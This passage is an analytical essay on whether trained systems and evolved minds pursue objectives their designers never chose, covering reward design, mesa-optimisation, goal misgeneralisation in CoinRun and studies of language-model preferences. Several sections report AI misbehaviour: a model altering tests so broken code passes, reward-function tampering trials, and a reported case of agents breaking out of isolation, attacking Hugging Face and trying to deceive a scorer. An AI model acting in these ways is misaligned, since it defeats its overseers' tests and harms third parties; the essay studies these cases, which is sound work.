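The model explains why we want things besides descendants, but not why someone would want no descendants at all. The animal in the model values reproductive success as well as food, and would do worse if it didn't. But valuing success improves its choices only if its estimates of what leads to success contain some information. If they contained none, only its tastes for things like food could guide it. That is probably closer to the situation of a lizard or a mouse, and perhaps of people before anyone understood much about reproduction.

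### Happiness as a measuring instrument

Rayo and Becker (2007), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, ask why happiness depends so much on comparisons, such as with our own past and our neighbours. They borrow economists' distinction between a principal, who sets rewards, and an agent, who acts on the principal's behalf, as when an owner pays a manager a bonus. In their comparison, which they call metaphorical, the evolutionary process is the principal and the individual is the agent.

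In a draft paper, Rayo and Becker (2005) model somebody who chooses how to look for fruit and then feels more or less happy depending on how much she finds. They assume two limits on her. Her happiness can't go above or below certain levels, because her brain is finite. She also can't tell two plans apart if the happiness she expects from them differs by less than some small amount. They then ask how her happiness would have to depend on the fruit she finds for her to find the most.

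Suppose a woman gathering fruit has happiness that runs from 0 to 1, and she can't notice differences smaller than 0.05. Her better plan brings in 10 kilos on average and her worse one 9, with luck typically adding or removing about 2. If her happiness rose steadily from 0 for no fruit to 1 for 100 kilos, the plans would differ by only 0.01, and she couldn't tell which was better. If it jumped from 0 to 1 at 9.5 kilos, the better plan would make her happy about 60 per cent of the time and the worse one about 40 per cent, a difference she would notice.

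If a good season raises the averages to 20 and 19, both plans almost always bring in more than 9.5 kilos, so she can no longer compare them unless the jump moves up. The model's main result is that happiness works best as a single jump of this kind, at a reference point that moves with what she could be expected to achieve. As the smallest difference she can notice shrinks towards zero, the reference point approaches the average result of her best plan.

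Her own past harvests help to predict that result, which is why people would get used to success. Her neighbours' harvests also help, because they depend on the same weather, which is why people would compare themselves with others. In the simplest version where conditions change, she is happy if she does at least as well as last time. If she always picks the best plan, only luck determines whether she is happy, and her average happiness never rises.

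We shouldn't take the sharp jump literally. Rayo and Becker get smoother curves if extreme happiness strains the body. They also assume that selection reached the best solution for hunter-gatherers and that we have inherited it. Psychologists already knew about habituation and envy, so a model that yields them shows that selection could have produced them for this reason, not that it did.

If the model is roughly right, though, someone who works hard to become lastingly happier wants something that her capacity for happiness isn't suited to provide. Robson and Samuelson describe a similar gap in *The evolution of decision and experienced utility* (2011). Psychologists report that people choose by "decision utilities", which routinely overestimate the utility they will experience. Robson and Samuelson argue that separating the two may have helped our ancestors to choose well over time. So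 "what she wants" might mean either what guides her choice or what she will enjoy.

In *Biological welfare economics*, Burnham and Phelan (2023) criticise economists for measuring a society's welfare by people's happiness, since our emotions evolved only because of their effects on behaviour. This is a good reason not to treat happiness as a neutral measure of how well a life is going. But pain also evolved because of its effects on behaviour, and it still matters to whoever is in pain.

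### Searching for the best reward

In both economic models, the individual already understands a good deal about its options. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) instead simulated a learner that starts with almost no knowledge, and they searched for the reward that would give it the highest fitness.

The hungry-thirsty world is a six-by-six grid with walls that have gaps. Food is always available in one corner and water in another, but the corners change between simulated lifetimes. The learner can move, eat or drink. After eating, it isn't hungry for one step, and its fitness rises by one for every step on which it isn't hungry. Drinking doesn't add to fitness, but a thirsty learner can't eat. After drinking, it has a one in ten chance of becoming thirsty again on each later step.

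The learner improves its behaviour by reinforcement learning, so it responds to reward, not fitness. The obvious reward is based on fitness, with one value when the learner is not hungry and another when it is. Singh and colleagues compared such rewards with others that could also depend on thirst. They tested 3,240 rewards in all, over lifetimes of 75,000 steps.

Many of the other rewards led to more eating than the best fitness-based reward did, and the advantage lasted throughout the learner's life. The most successful reward gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, 1.0 for being thirsty but not hungry, and 0.5 for being neither. Since the learner was hungry most of the time, the important difference was the 0.04 between the two negative values, which penalised thirst. Every reward that beat the best fitness-based one penalised thirst in this way.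 When the penalty was too large, the learner kept itself from getting thirsty but didn't eat enough.

The best reward differed from fitness because the learner needed help to discover why water mattered. If only eating is rewarding, the learner needs long experience to find out that drinking makes eating possible. A dislike of thirst helps it learn this sooner, because the connection between water and food is the same in every lifetime. It still has to learn where food and water are, since their locations change between lifetimes.

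Singh and colleagues tried every reward on a prepared list, which isn't how natural selection works. Niekum's *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2010) used a program that evolved rewards over generations in the same grid. The evolved rewards also performed better than the fitness-based one, and slightly better than the best on the list.

*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, describes another experiment, in which food appeared inside boxes only in the second half of the learner's life, so its fitness could not rise during the first 10,000 steps. The best reward function still made a box that was just opening less unpleasant than a closed one. The learner therefore spent the first half of its life opening boxes, and could eat efficiently as soon as food appeared. The paper compares this with children's play and with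 monkeys that work for hours on mechanical puzzles without any other reward.

The benefit can be very large. In Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, a simulated bird looks for worms at the ends of three corridors. It can't see a worm until it is on the same square, and it can't remember which corridors it has just searched. The designer's goal is for it to eat as many worms as possible. Sorg and colleagues rewarded some birds only for eating, and others mostly for doing things they hadn't done recently. The average results for 200,000 steps work out at roughly these numbers of worms:

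| Bird | Worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Rewarded only for eating | 2 |
| Moving at random | 1,200 |
| Rewarded mostly for novelty | 14,900 |
| Able to keep track of where it has searched | 23,100 |

The bird that cared only about the designer's goal did worst, perhaps because it kept acting on a mistaken belief about where the worms were. The other bird liked novelty, which led it to search all the corridors.

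In another experiment, the bird could see the worm but could plan only a few steps ahead. Valuing novelty helped it here too, but the benefit disappeared once the bird could plan eight steps ahead, enough to reach any worm. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits would never benefit from goals that differ from its designer's. This agrees with Samuelson and Swinkels's result that an animal with accurate estimates needs no separate taste for food.

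These worlds are tiny, and nobody has shown that anything matters to the learners in them. But the results show that pursuing something other than fitness can produce more fitness, as long as the world resembles those where the reward worked. If thirst no longer prevented eating, the learner in the grid would still dislike being thirsty and waste time walking to the water.

### Children, food and land

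People now live in a very different world from their ancestors. The United Nations estimated in 2022 that nearly a billion women use some form of contraception, which lets people have sex without having children. In 2024 it estimated average fertility worldwide at about 2.25 births per woman, down from about five in the 1960s. More than half of all countries are below 2.1, roughly the level at which a generation replaces itself. South Korea's rate fell to 0.72 in 2023 and recovered only to 0.75 in 2024. At 0.72, a hundred people would have about 36 children and 13 grandchildren.

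People who have few children could still be maximising their fitness, because parents with fewer children can spend more on each, and those children might then have more children of their own. Hillard Kaplan and colleagues tested this in 1995 with data on about 7,000 men in Albuquerque, New Mexico. Men with fewer children had children who were better educated and better paid, but they didn't have more grandchildren.

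Anna Goodman and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2012 after following the descendants of about 14,000 people born in Uppsala, Sweden, between 1915 and 1929. Small families did better in education and income over several generations but left fewer descendants. They might still gain a reproductive advantage in some future famine or war, but there is no sign of one so far.

A 2025 United Nations Population Fund survey of 14 countries found that nearly one in five adults of reproductive age expected to have fewer children than they wanted, often for financial reasons. Low fertility figures therefore combine people who don't want children with people who do but give priority to something else or can't afford them. Neither group is maximising its fitness, but only the first lacks the desire that we might expect selection to have favoured.

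Our tastes in food are weaker evidence. A strong liking for sugar and fat suited people who often ran short of both, but it now contributes to obesity, which the World Health Organization estimates affected about one adult in six in 2022. Obesity harms health, but heart disease and diabetes often come late in life, after people have had their children, so the effect on fitness may be much smaller.

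But behavioural ecologists, who study how behaviour affects reproduction, have found many cases in which people act in ways that selection would favour. Kristen Hawkes and colleagues reported in 1982 that Aché foragers in Paraguay generally pursued a food only if doing so would increase the calories they gained per hour. Monique Borgerhoff Mulder found that Kipsigis women in Kenya tended to marry the men who could offer them the most land, and that women with more land raised more children. Even in modern Britain, men with higher incomes had more children, mainly because fewer of them remained childless, according to Daniel Nettle and Thomas Pollet's 2008 study of men born in one week of 1958.

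These findings suggest that human behaviour still has some connection with fitness. They don't show that people aim at fitness, because someone who only wanted food, land or a secure home would do the same things in these circumstances. To tell the two apart, we need cases where someone pursuing fitness would act differently from someone pursuing other goals, just as psychologists made the pellets unpleasant to find out why a rat was pressing the lever. Contraception is one such case, and people use it in enormous numbers. Sperm banks are another. If men wanted descendants above all, they would compete to donate, and the banks wouldn't have to pay them.

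### Genes and persons

The psychologist Keith Stanovich argues in *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004) that we should distinguish the interests of genes from those of the person who carries them. The two usually coincide, as when we avoid fires and cliffs. But some impulses that helped to spread genes harm the person, such as a craving that ruins his health. Other goals, such as sex with contraception, benefit the person but not the genes. Stanovich holds that when the two sets of interests conflict, rationality means serving the person.

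He thinks that our quick, automatic responses are more likely to serve the genes' interests, and that slower reasoning is more likely to serve our own. One of his examples is a puzzle devised by Peter Wason. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show A, K, 8 and 5. People have to say which cards they must turn over to check the rule "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". Most choose A and 8, but the right answer is A and 5, because a vowel behind the 5 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 8 could.

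Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argued in 1994 that the usual choice is an efficient way to gather evidence in everyday life, where most rules concern fairly rare things. Stanovich and Richard West found that students with higher scores on general ability tests were more likely to choose A and 5. Stanovich concludes that a response can be well adapted to the usual environment and still fail to achieve the person's current goal.

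A person's interests are not simply whatever slow reasoning recommends. A father's love for his daughter is as automatic as any craving, and probably helped to spread genes too, but it may be what he cares about most. Stanovich points out that reasoning can also serve goals that someone has absorbed from others without examining them. To find out which goals are a person's own, we have to ask which ones the person would keep after thinking about them, not which ones selection favoured, and the person may well keep many that selection favoured.

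### Choosing to have no children

Suppose two women, Ana and Beth, have each decided after careful thought that they don't want children. Ana picks a method of contraception that fails in one year out of a hundred. Beth doesn't look up the figures and picks one that fails in one year out of five. Over five years, Ana has about a 5 per cent chance of becoming pregnant and Beth about a 67 per cent chance. If we score them by fitness, Beth made the better choice. But she made it by misjudging how to get what she wanted, so it would be odd to call hers the more intelligent choice.

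The two women also differ in how well their expectations fit the world they live in, which fitness alone doesn't reveal. Selection's expectation, if we can call it that, is only a record of how often things happened to past generations. The lizard's habit of digging spread where the chance of frost was above 0.2. If the chance falls to 0.05, digging lowers fitness by 20 units and saves only 5 on average, but the lizard still digs. Ana's expectation is about a method that none of her distant ancestors had, and she can revise that expectation as soon as she reads new figures.

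Cosmides and Tooby's definitions don't distinguish between the two women. Ana exploits a new local condition, as improvisational intelligence requires, but the outcome isn't adaptive. Their definition can still count her mind as intelligent because it concerns what selection designed the mind to do, not what she does with it. But by that standard, Beth's mind may be just as intelligent. To explain why Ana's decision was better, we need to refer to what she wanted and could have known.

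We can criticise Ana's aims as well as her methods without bringing in fitness. If she decided against children because she expected to be much happier for the rest of her life, she probably made a poor forecast, at least if Rayo and Becker are right about how happiness adjusts. A woman who has children because she expects them to make her permanently happier would be making a similar mistake. But if Ana simply didn't want to raise a child, neither her later moods nor her lack of descendants would show that she chose badly.

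## Whether trained systems have objectives their designers did not give them

Ana doesn't aim at fitness, although natural selection shaped much of what she wants. Training also favours some results over others, so a trained network may likewise have aims that differ from its training objective. But people set that objective, and they can tell us what they meant by it.

The engineer who trained the greenhouse heater wrote the reward, but not the rule the heater learned from it. More people and processes shape what a language model does. Its developer first trains it to predict text, then usually trains it further with rewards, such as for answers that people like or code that passes tests. A company that puts the model into a product may add standing instructions, and a user asks for something specific. Suppose the user asks the model to repair a program, and it alters the tests so that the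 broken program passes. Altering the tests might have scored well in training, but neither the user nor the developer wanted it.

People can choose a task and a score without determining what a network will do in situations that never came up in training. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil hold that humans still prescribe what artificial systems end up doing, which is true of the task. AlphaFold, for instance, predicts the shapes of proteins because people chose that task for it.

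### What a network is for and what it pursues

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) distinguish a system's purpose, which is what somebody optimised it to do, from its goal, which is what the system itself optimises for, if anything. They call something an *optimiser* if it searches through possible plans or outputs for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything. Its designer did the searching, by comparing ways to close a bottle. Training is also an optimiser, since it searches through possible values for a network's parameters. The network it finds may be another optimiser, or it may be more like the bottle cap.

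If the network is an optimiser, it has a learned objective, which Hubinger and colleagues call its *mesa-objective*, from the Greek for "below". After training, the network's actions depend on this objective and no longer on the training objective. Someone who sees only the network's behaviour can infer a *behavioural objective*, the one it appears to pursue.

In one example, an agent learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. An agent that heads for doors and one that heads for red things would score the same in all of these mazes, so the reward can't favour either. In mazes with blue doors and other red objects, the first would go to the doors and the second to the red objects. Which kind of agent the training produces depends on what is easier for the network to learn, and the engineer may never have thought about that.

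On this account, a network that follows a good rule without searching has no learned objective, however purposeful it looks. Leela's chess network looks ahead, which suggests that training can produce at least part of a search. But Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that they only assume search gives a network a coherent objective, and they say a network may not need search to have one.

They also split the designer's problem in two. *Outer alignment* means making the training objective match what people want, and *inner alignment* means making the learned objective match the training objective. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy describe how outer alignment can fail because the rewards people write often mix what they want for its own sake with what they want only as a means. If the engineer penalises the heater for every night the greenhouse is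 cold, because cold kills crops, the heater might learn to warm an empty greenhouse. This would waste the grower's fuel even though the heater's learned objective matched the training objective perfectly.

*Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem* (2023), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), summarises a criticism by the AI researcher Alex Turner. He criticises the strategy of writing down very accurately what we want, training an AI on it, and getting the AI to care about exactly that and nothing else. He argues that every step involves either a serious difficulty we could avoid or an assumption we don't need. The strategy does seem to require more than we require of parents, who can raise a kind child without first defining kindness.

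### What reward does

Turner argued in 2022 that the common description of reinforcement learning as learning to maximise reward confuses what reward does to a network with what the network pursues. Reward changes the network so that whatever led to the rewarded action is more likely to happen again in similar situations. Suppose someone presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot acted because it recognised the rubbish and steered towards the bin, so the reward strengthens those steps. It didn't act to get the button pressed, so there is no such motive to strengthen. If the robot later finds out what the button does, it may even avoid pressing it, since that would train it to press buttons instead of clearing up rubbish.

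Turner argues that although training keeps changes that increase reward, it need not produce a network that seeks reward, because it also favours anything that regularly came with the reward. If a robot got a reward only when rubbish reached the bin, training favoured putting rubbish in the bin as strongly as getting reward. He adds that natural selection favoured fitness without producing people who aim at fitness. This is a fair counterexample to the general claim that favouring a result produces something that aims at it, but it doesn't show how often the claim holds for networks.

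Turner's argument was mainly about learning methods that adjust a network's behaviour directly. Other agents, such as AIXI, predict how much reward each plan would bring and carry out the plan with the highest prediction. Reward is clearly the objective of such an agent, and Turner accepts this about AIXI. So to tell whether an agent pursues reward, we have to know how it chooses its actions, not just that it learned from reward.

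Language models raise a difficulty that Turner later said he had overlooked. Unlike the robot, a language model has read a great deal about reward before it receives any, including descriptions of AI systems that seek it. If the model sometimes acts because it expects a reward, training could strengthen that tendency. By 2025 Turner thought reward-seeking more likely than he had in 2022, though he still predicted that ordinary training wouldn't produce it on its own.

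Turner proposes that an agent is a reward-seeker if it would reliably rather get the reward without doing the task than do the task without getting the reward. A model that writes the expected answers into a program to pass its tests doesn't clearly meet this condition, because it may only have learned that this is a way to finish. Turner cites an experiment in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic led a model by stages towards editing its own reward function. The model edited the function in well under 1 per cent of about 33,000 trials. This is some evidence that it wasn't seeking reward, but it might also have left the function alone because earlier training had discouraged any tampering.

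*Two notions of a goal* suggests that "goal" can mean either a target state, which an agent tries to bring about, or a success metric, which determines what it learns. For example, a cook might try to make her soup thick and learn from whether her guests ask for more. Thick soup is her target state, and the guests' requests are the success metric, which determines what she will aim for next time. She may or may not want the requests as well. People learn while they act, so both kinds of goal affect them at once. Once a network's training stops, the success metric no longer affects it, and only its target states, if it has any, can guide what it does.

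### A coin in a different place

Game-playing agents show how behaviour can differ from the training objective. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin earned a reward of 10 and was the only source of reward. During training it was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

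Counting coins alone would hide this. In a later study, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels where the coin was placed at random. A baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent, since a player running to the right often hits the coin by accident. The study attributes the small difference to the trained agent's skill in avoiding monsters and lava, and reports seeing the agent run straight past the coin.

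Further tests by Langosco and colleagues suggested that the agent was simply moving right, not heading for the wall. The possibility that it had no objective at all is harder to rule out. We could build the rule "go right and jump over whatever is in the way" into a device, much as the engineer built 0.2 into the threshold heater. Langosco and colleagues define this kind of failure partly by requiring that Orseau and colleagues' comparison favour an agent over a device. But they calculated that comparison only for a simple grid, so it doesn't show whether the CoinRun agent meets the requirement.

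Changing the training levels, but not the reward, fixed the problem. When just 2 per cent of the training levels had the coin in a random place, the agent was much more likely to go for the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports an independent replication in which spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough. So designers influence what an agent pursues partly through the situations they train it in, and they can do so without realising it.

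Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. In the 102 trials where it could reach the gem without crossing the red line, it went to the gem 89 per cent of the time. This was a mistake only if the designers wanted a line, and the same training and choice would have been a success if they had wanted something yellow. As with Dennett's coin-tester, we can't say whether the agent went wrong without knowing what people wanted it for.

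In another game, an agent collected keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned reward. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was valuable. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although this only delayed its reward. It may have come to value keys for their own sake, like the simulated learner that avoided thirst even when it was food that raised its fitness. But an agent whose only objective was to open chests, and which wrongly expected keys to be scarce, would do the same.

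CoinRun has the same ambiguity. Langosco and colleagues note that an agent might fail to recognise a coin in an unfamiliar place, in which case the fault would lie in its perception or expectations, not its objective. We infer an agent's objectives by assuming something about its expectations, and vice versa, so we can rarely tell from a single surprising action which of them is responsible.

### What language models choose

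We can at least ask a language model what it prefers. If its preferences are consistent enough, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory lets us describe it as maximising a utility. *Utility Engineering* (2025) looked for that consistency by giving models many choices between pairs of outcomes. In the method it used, each outcome x has an average utility μ_x and a variance σ_x², which allows for some wavering, and the probability that the model chooses x over y is

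P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x is 1 higher than y on average and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. But no numbers will fit preferences that run in a cycle. Larger models had fewer cycles and fitted the formula better. *Utility Engineering* concludes that models appear to form more coherent values as they become more capable.

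Trainers presumably didn't intend some of these preferences. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, mention that such tests have shown models valuing people of some nationalities above others. But a model can give coherent answers without having a coherent set of wishes. A model trained on human writing might be predicting what a certain kind of person would answer, and a larger model would make that prediction more consistently. The tests also force a choice, so they produce a ranking even if the model has no preference between the outcomes until it is asked.

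The ranking also depends on who seems to be asking and why. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) put similar choices to models in different settings, such as material for a video blog or for Reddit. It found that 60.8 per cent of outcomes changed rank between at least one pair of settings. All five models moved towards the Global South in the video-blog setting and towards the Global North in the supposedly neutral one. The exchange rates between outcomes, meaning how much of one is worth a given amount of another, changed by a median factor of 2.47. A change of that size would turn an exchange rate of ten to one into about 25 to one or about 4 to one.

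These shifts were much larger than those caused by chance or small changes of wording. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* points out that the neutral setting of earlier tests was just one setting, and often an unusual one. But it doesn't establish whether the models' preferences changed or only their guesses about what the user expected.

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) found similar variation when 30 models chose between a short-term and a long-term option. Changing the setting, such as by making the chooser the head of a household, moved some models' choices by more than 20 percentage points and hardly affected others. The order of the options could also matter, and for Anthropic's Claude models it mattered most when the long-term option was 20 to 50 years away. People's choices also depend on how options are presented, and we still think people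 want things, so a model whose choice reverses when the options are swapped may still have objectives.

*Mind the Gap* (2026) describes a shift in research on language models from surveys to choices in detailed scenarios, much as economists learned to study what people do as well as what they say. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) goes further by requiring models to carry out the tasks they choose. It tested twenty models from ten providers and found that they had similar preferences. For example, they preferred questions that involved explaining concepts or troubleshooting.

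The models' taste for troubleshooting might be a shared side effect of training, since the companies train on similar text and reward similar kinds of helpfulness. It is unlikely that all ten companies chose it deliberately. The models might also be choosing work they tend to do well, which could reflect a wish to succeed or just a habit of accepting familiar requests. And although a model has to do the task it picks, it isn't clear that doing a disliked task is bad for it in the way an hour of dull work is bad for a person.

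If a preference is an objective, it should affect behaviour outside the test that revealed it. Zhou and Ackerman checked this by offering to reward models' good work with outcomes the models had ranked highly. They concluded that coherent preferences in choice tests aren't evidence that those preferences motivate a model or affect what it does elsewhere. An incentive may also fail because the model doesn't believe the offer or is already doing its best. Still, a rat that wants sugar pellets will learn to press a lever for them, and nobody has shown that a language model's answers about nationalities reflect preferences that guide its behaviour in a similar way.

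### Agents that wanted to understand the scorer

It may be easier to see what a model pursues when doing a task and scoring well on it require different actions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a large case of this. Two investigators from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying records of what had happened there that July.

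OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of computer security skills. Each agent had to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, by using one specified weakness in a target program. Under the instructions, any other approach counted as a failure. But the test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets can't be exploited through the specified weakness, so the task was impossible for many agents. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

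By then the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without using the specified weaknesses. However, they had inferred from a paper about the test that a scorer would read the record of their work and reject flags they had got in the wrong way. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags. Instead they spent days trying to find out how to deceive the supposed scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face largely because they hoped to find clues about the scorer there.

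METR used AI agents to classify the reasoning of 100 of the attackers, all of whom had joined in the busiest hour. It found that 97 had expressed interest in the scorer or its code, 89 in solutions or other agents' records, and 21 in helping other agents. About 60 per cent seemed to be mainly trying to understand the scorer, and about 30 per cent mainly trying to get solutions or records. METR didn't have time to check these classifications carefully, and says the two main motives were often hard to tell apart.

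Even if the classifications are right, understanding the scorer was probably a means to something else. An agent might want to understand it to pass, and might want to pass because training had rewarded passing or because it thought the user had asked for that. A reader of Planned Obsolescence, a blog where one of the investigators wrote about the case, suggested that the agents were just trying very hard to complete their task. That explains a lot, but the task included a restriction on how to complete it. The agents often acknowledged breaking this restriction, and one refused to join the attack because it was malicious. So most of them were not pursuing everything the user had asked for.

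The agents did not simply pursue their own scores. Some took part in experiments that would probably make them fail, so that others could learn from the result. One agent with a large budget left was reluctant to end its run, but others persuaded it to. It reasoned in part that its own utility might already be "near zero", because it had seen its flag too early and believed the scorer would disqualify it. If it expected to fail anyway, it gave up little by helping. Other agents worked on problems unrelated to their own tasks and described this as altruistic.

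This cooperation has less flattering explanations. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to work with other agents in certain cases. They may also have treated messages from other agents like instructions from a user. In either case, training would have contributed to their readiness to help, though nobody would have intended them to help in this way.

Whatever the objective was, the agents formed some of the expectations themselves. One agent considered an experiment on the scorer, estimated that it might help in less than 5 per cent of cases, put the risk of ruining its own task at perhaps more than 20 per cent, and decided against it. Like the forecasting heater, it compared the results of acting and not acting, but it had to come up with both the options and the figures itself. Although an agent's written reasoning may not be what drives its behaviour, the mistaken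 belief about the scorer explains days of activity that would otherwise make no sense, and OpenAI didn't share that belief.

It would help to change one thing at a time, as psychologists did when they made the pellets unpleasant. If someone told the agents truthfully that only the flag counted, and they stopped trying to learn about the scorer, then understanding the scorer was only a means. If someone told them that their scores no longer counted but the user still wanted honest results, we could see whether they cared about the user's request. METR had no access to the research model behind about 95 per cent of these agents, so it couldn't run such tests on that model. It also agreed not to investigate how training had produced the behaviour. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which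 agents from major developers defied their users, escaped from tests or faked results. METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and study their training data.

### Whether selection is like training

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that we should have expected trained systems to pursue things nobody chose. They compare training to natural selection because both keep whatever scores well without controlling what the resulting mind will want. Humans inherited a taste for sweetness that was useful because sweet foods supplied energy, but people now satisfy it with sweeteners such as sucralose, which supply almost none. Someone who knew only what selection favoured could hardly have predicted this.

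Hubinger and colleagues draw the same comparison, with evolution as the optimising process and brains as its product. But they call it an evocative analogy that they don't expect to hold up under close scrutiny, and an existence proof only to some extent. It makes their idea easier to grasp, but we can't use it to estimate how likely a network is to depart from its training objective.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, disputes a related use of the comparison. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted jump in AI abilities, in which training produces something inside the AI that gains abilities much faster than training can add them, just as human culture added abilities faster than evolution did. Pope answers that training changes the numbers that produce a network's behaviour, whereas selection changes genes, which set up a brain's learning rules and rewards.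 The brain then learns its behaviour during life.

People learn far faster than evolution changes their genes. If a person learned something from every waking second for twenty years, at sixteen hours a day, that would make about 420 million lessons, while selection acts on that person's genes only through how many children they leave. Pope says that nearly everything animals learned was lost when they died, until humans began to pass it on through culture. That allowed human abilities to grow suddenly, but training a network already keeps what it has learned from one step to the next, so networks can't make a similar jump by starting to retain what they learn.

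On this view, a person's upbringing resembles training more than evolution does, and genes are more like the code and rewards that engineers write. Pope has also argued that people's liking for ice cream is consistent with the reward they learned from. They tasted ice cream, their brains rewarded them for it, and they came to want more. The mismatch is between that reward and fitness. In Hubinger and colleagues' terms, evolution would have failed at outer alignment, and its failure would tell us little about inner alignment.

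This seems right about ice cream, but it doesn't make people's objectives the same as their rewards. Someone who believes heroin would be intensely rewarding may refuse it for that very reason, because he cares about his family and work. Turner uses a case like this to argue that learning from reward doesn't force anyone to pursue whatever would be most rewarding. So even if we compare training with a person's upbringing, as Pope prefers, we should expect some difference between what the learner was rewarded for and what it wants. The difference may be smaller than in evolution, which selected for fitness but produced people who use contraception.

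*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that Pope moves too quickly from explaining one episode in human history to ruling out evolution as evidence of any kind. If we rejected every comparison whose mechanism we understood and that didn't apply directly to AI, we would have hardly any comparisons left. This is a good argument against ruling out all evolutionary evidence. But anyone who uses this evidence still has to say which feature training shares with selection, and the answer may be different for abilities and for objectives.

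The comparison also works better for some animals than for others. Selection shaped the lizard's digging fairly directly, since the lizard doesn't have to learn it. In that respect, the lizard is more like a trained network than a person is. *Two notions of a goal* notes that humans are born with very few target states, such as suckling, and learn the rest from feedback. Like humans, the capuchin monkeys with their stones keep some of what others have learned.

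A trained agent can behave as if it had the wrong objective. The CoinRun agent did so after ordinary training with the right reward, which is more direct evidence than anything about sweeteners, though it concerns a small network in a simple game. Evolution adds a case involving minds that certainly have objectives.

Recent agents also weaken one of the contrasts Pope draws, since they can learn a good deal after training. On the OpenAI message board, an agent whose run was nearly over handed its notes to another agent with more time, which used them to organise hundreds of others. Agents invented conventions, such as personal mailboxes, that others copied. A later group found the board and adopted the first group's method of signing messages. Agents also picked up new aims. Many arrived with one impossible task and within hours were working on a project that another agent had assigned them,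 without any change to their network weights and without any reward.

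## Which definition suits machines

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were skilful at something neither OpenAI nor the test's creators wanted. If they had objectives of their own, that skill counts as intelligence under the standard definition. Russell doesn't think we should judge machines this way. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he says that the definition is reasonable for humans because we are entitled to pursue our own objectives, but that machines are not entitled to pursue theirs. Under his revised definition, machines should pursue our objectives and are judged by how far their actions can be expected to achieve them.

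He also compares a robot with an employee. An employer has to offer pay or promotion because the employee wants things the employer doesn't, whereas a robot "has no interests of its own". This is a factual claim about robots, while the claim about entitlement is a moral one. We hardly need the moral claim if robots have no interests, since they then lose nothing by serving ours, but it needs a defence if some machines do have interests. A horse has interests, for example, so people who make it pull a cart need some other justification.

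Entitlement also seems to have little to do with intelligence. A burglar isn't entitled to other people's jewellery, but we can still call her intelligent if she works out how to get past a new kind of alarm. So a machine's skill in pursuing an objective can still count as intelligence even if the machine isn't entitled to that objective.

Russell has a better reason: it isn't rational for people to deploy machines with fixed objectives that may well differ from their own. His example is social media algorithms that aim to maximise clicks, which he says learn to make people's clicks more predictable. This reason applies whether or not machines have interests, but it concerns what we should build rather than what intelligence is. Russell seems to accept this when he says AI should move from a "unary" notion, the optimisation of a given objective, to a "binary" notion of machines that benefit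 humans.

### A game with one payoff

Russell makes the proposal precise with *assistance games*. In the simplest kind, a person and a robot share a single payoff, which depends on what the person wants. Only the person knows what that is. The robot starts with a probability for each thing she might want and revises these probabilities as it watches her.

If the robot could learn nothing more, its uncertainty would make no difference, because it could work out the average value of each action and choose the highest. But if the person may still reveal something, the robot has a reason to keep other actions available. A greenhouse heater designed this way wouldn't treat the 100 for the crop as fixed. If the grower turned it off on a frosty night, the heater would take this as evidence that the greenhouse was empty.

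The person can also choose her actions to teach the robot, and how well this works depends on how the robot interprets them. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) describe a person and a robot who take turns adding blocks to a structure. The person wants either an L or another shape. At a certain point, a block on top and a block at the side are equally useful for the L, but only the block at the side is useful for the other shape.

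Suppose the person wants the other shape, but the robot gives this a probability of only 0.2. She puts a block at the side. If the robot assumes that she builds as she would alone, it reckons that someone who wanted the L would have made this move half the time. Its new probability for the other shape is

0.2 × 1 / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.33

so it finishes the L. It would also have finished the L if she had put her block on top, so no move of hers could have got her the shape she wanted. A better robot takes into account that she is trying to tell it something. Someone who wanted the L would have made this clear with a block on top, so a block at the side must mean the other shape.

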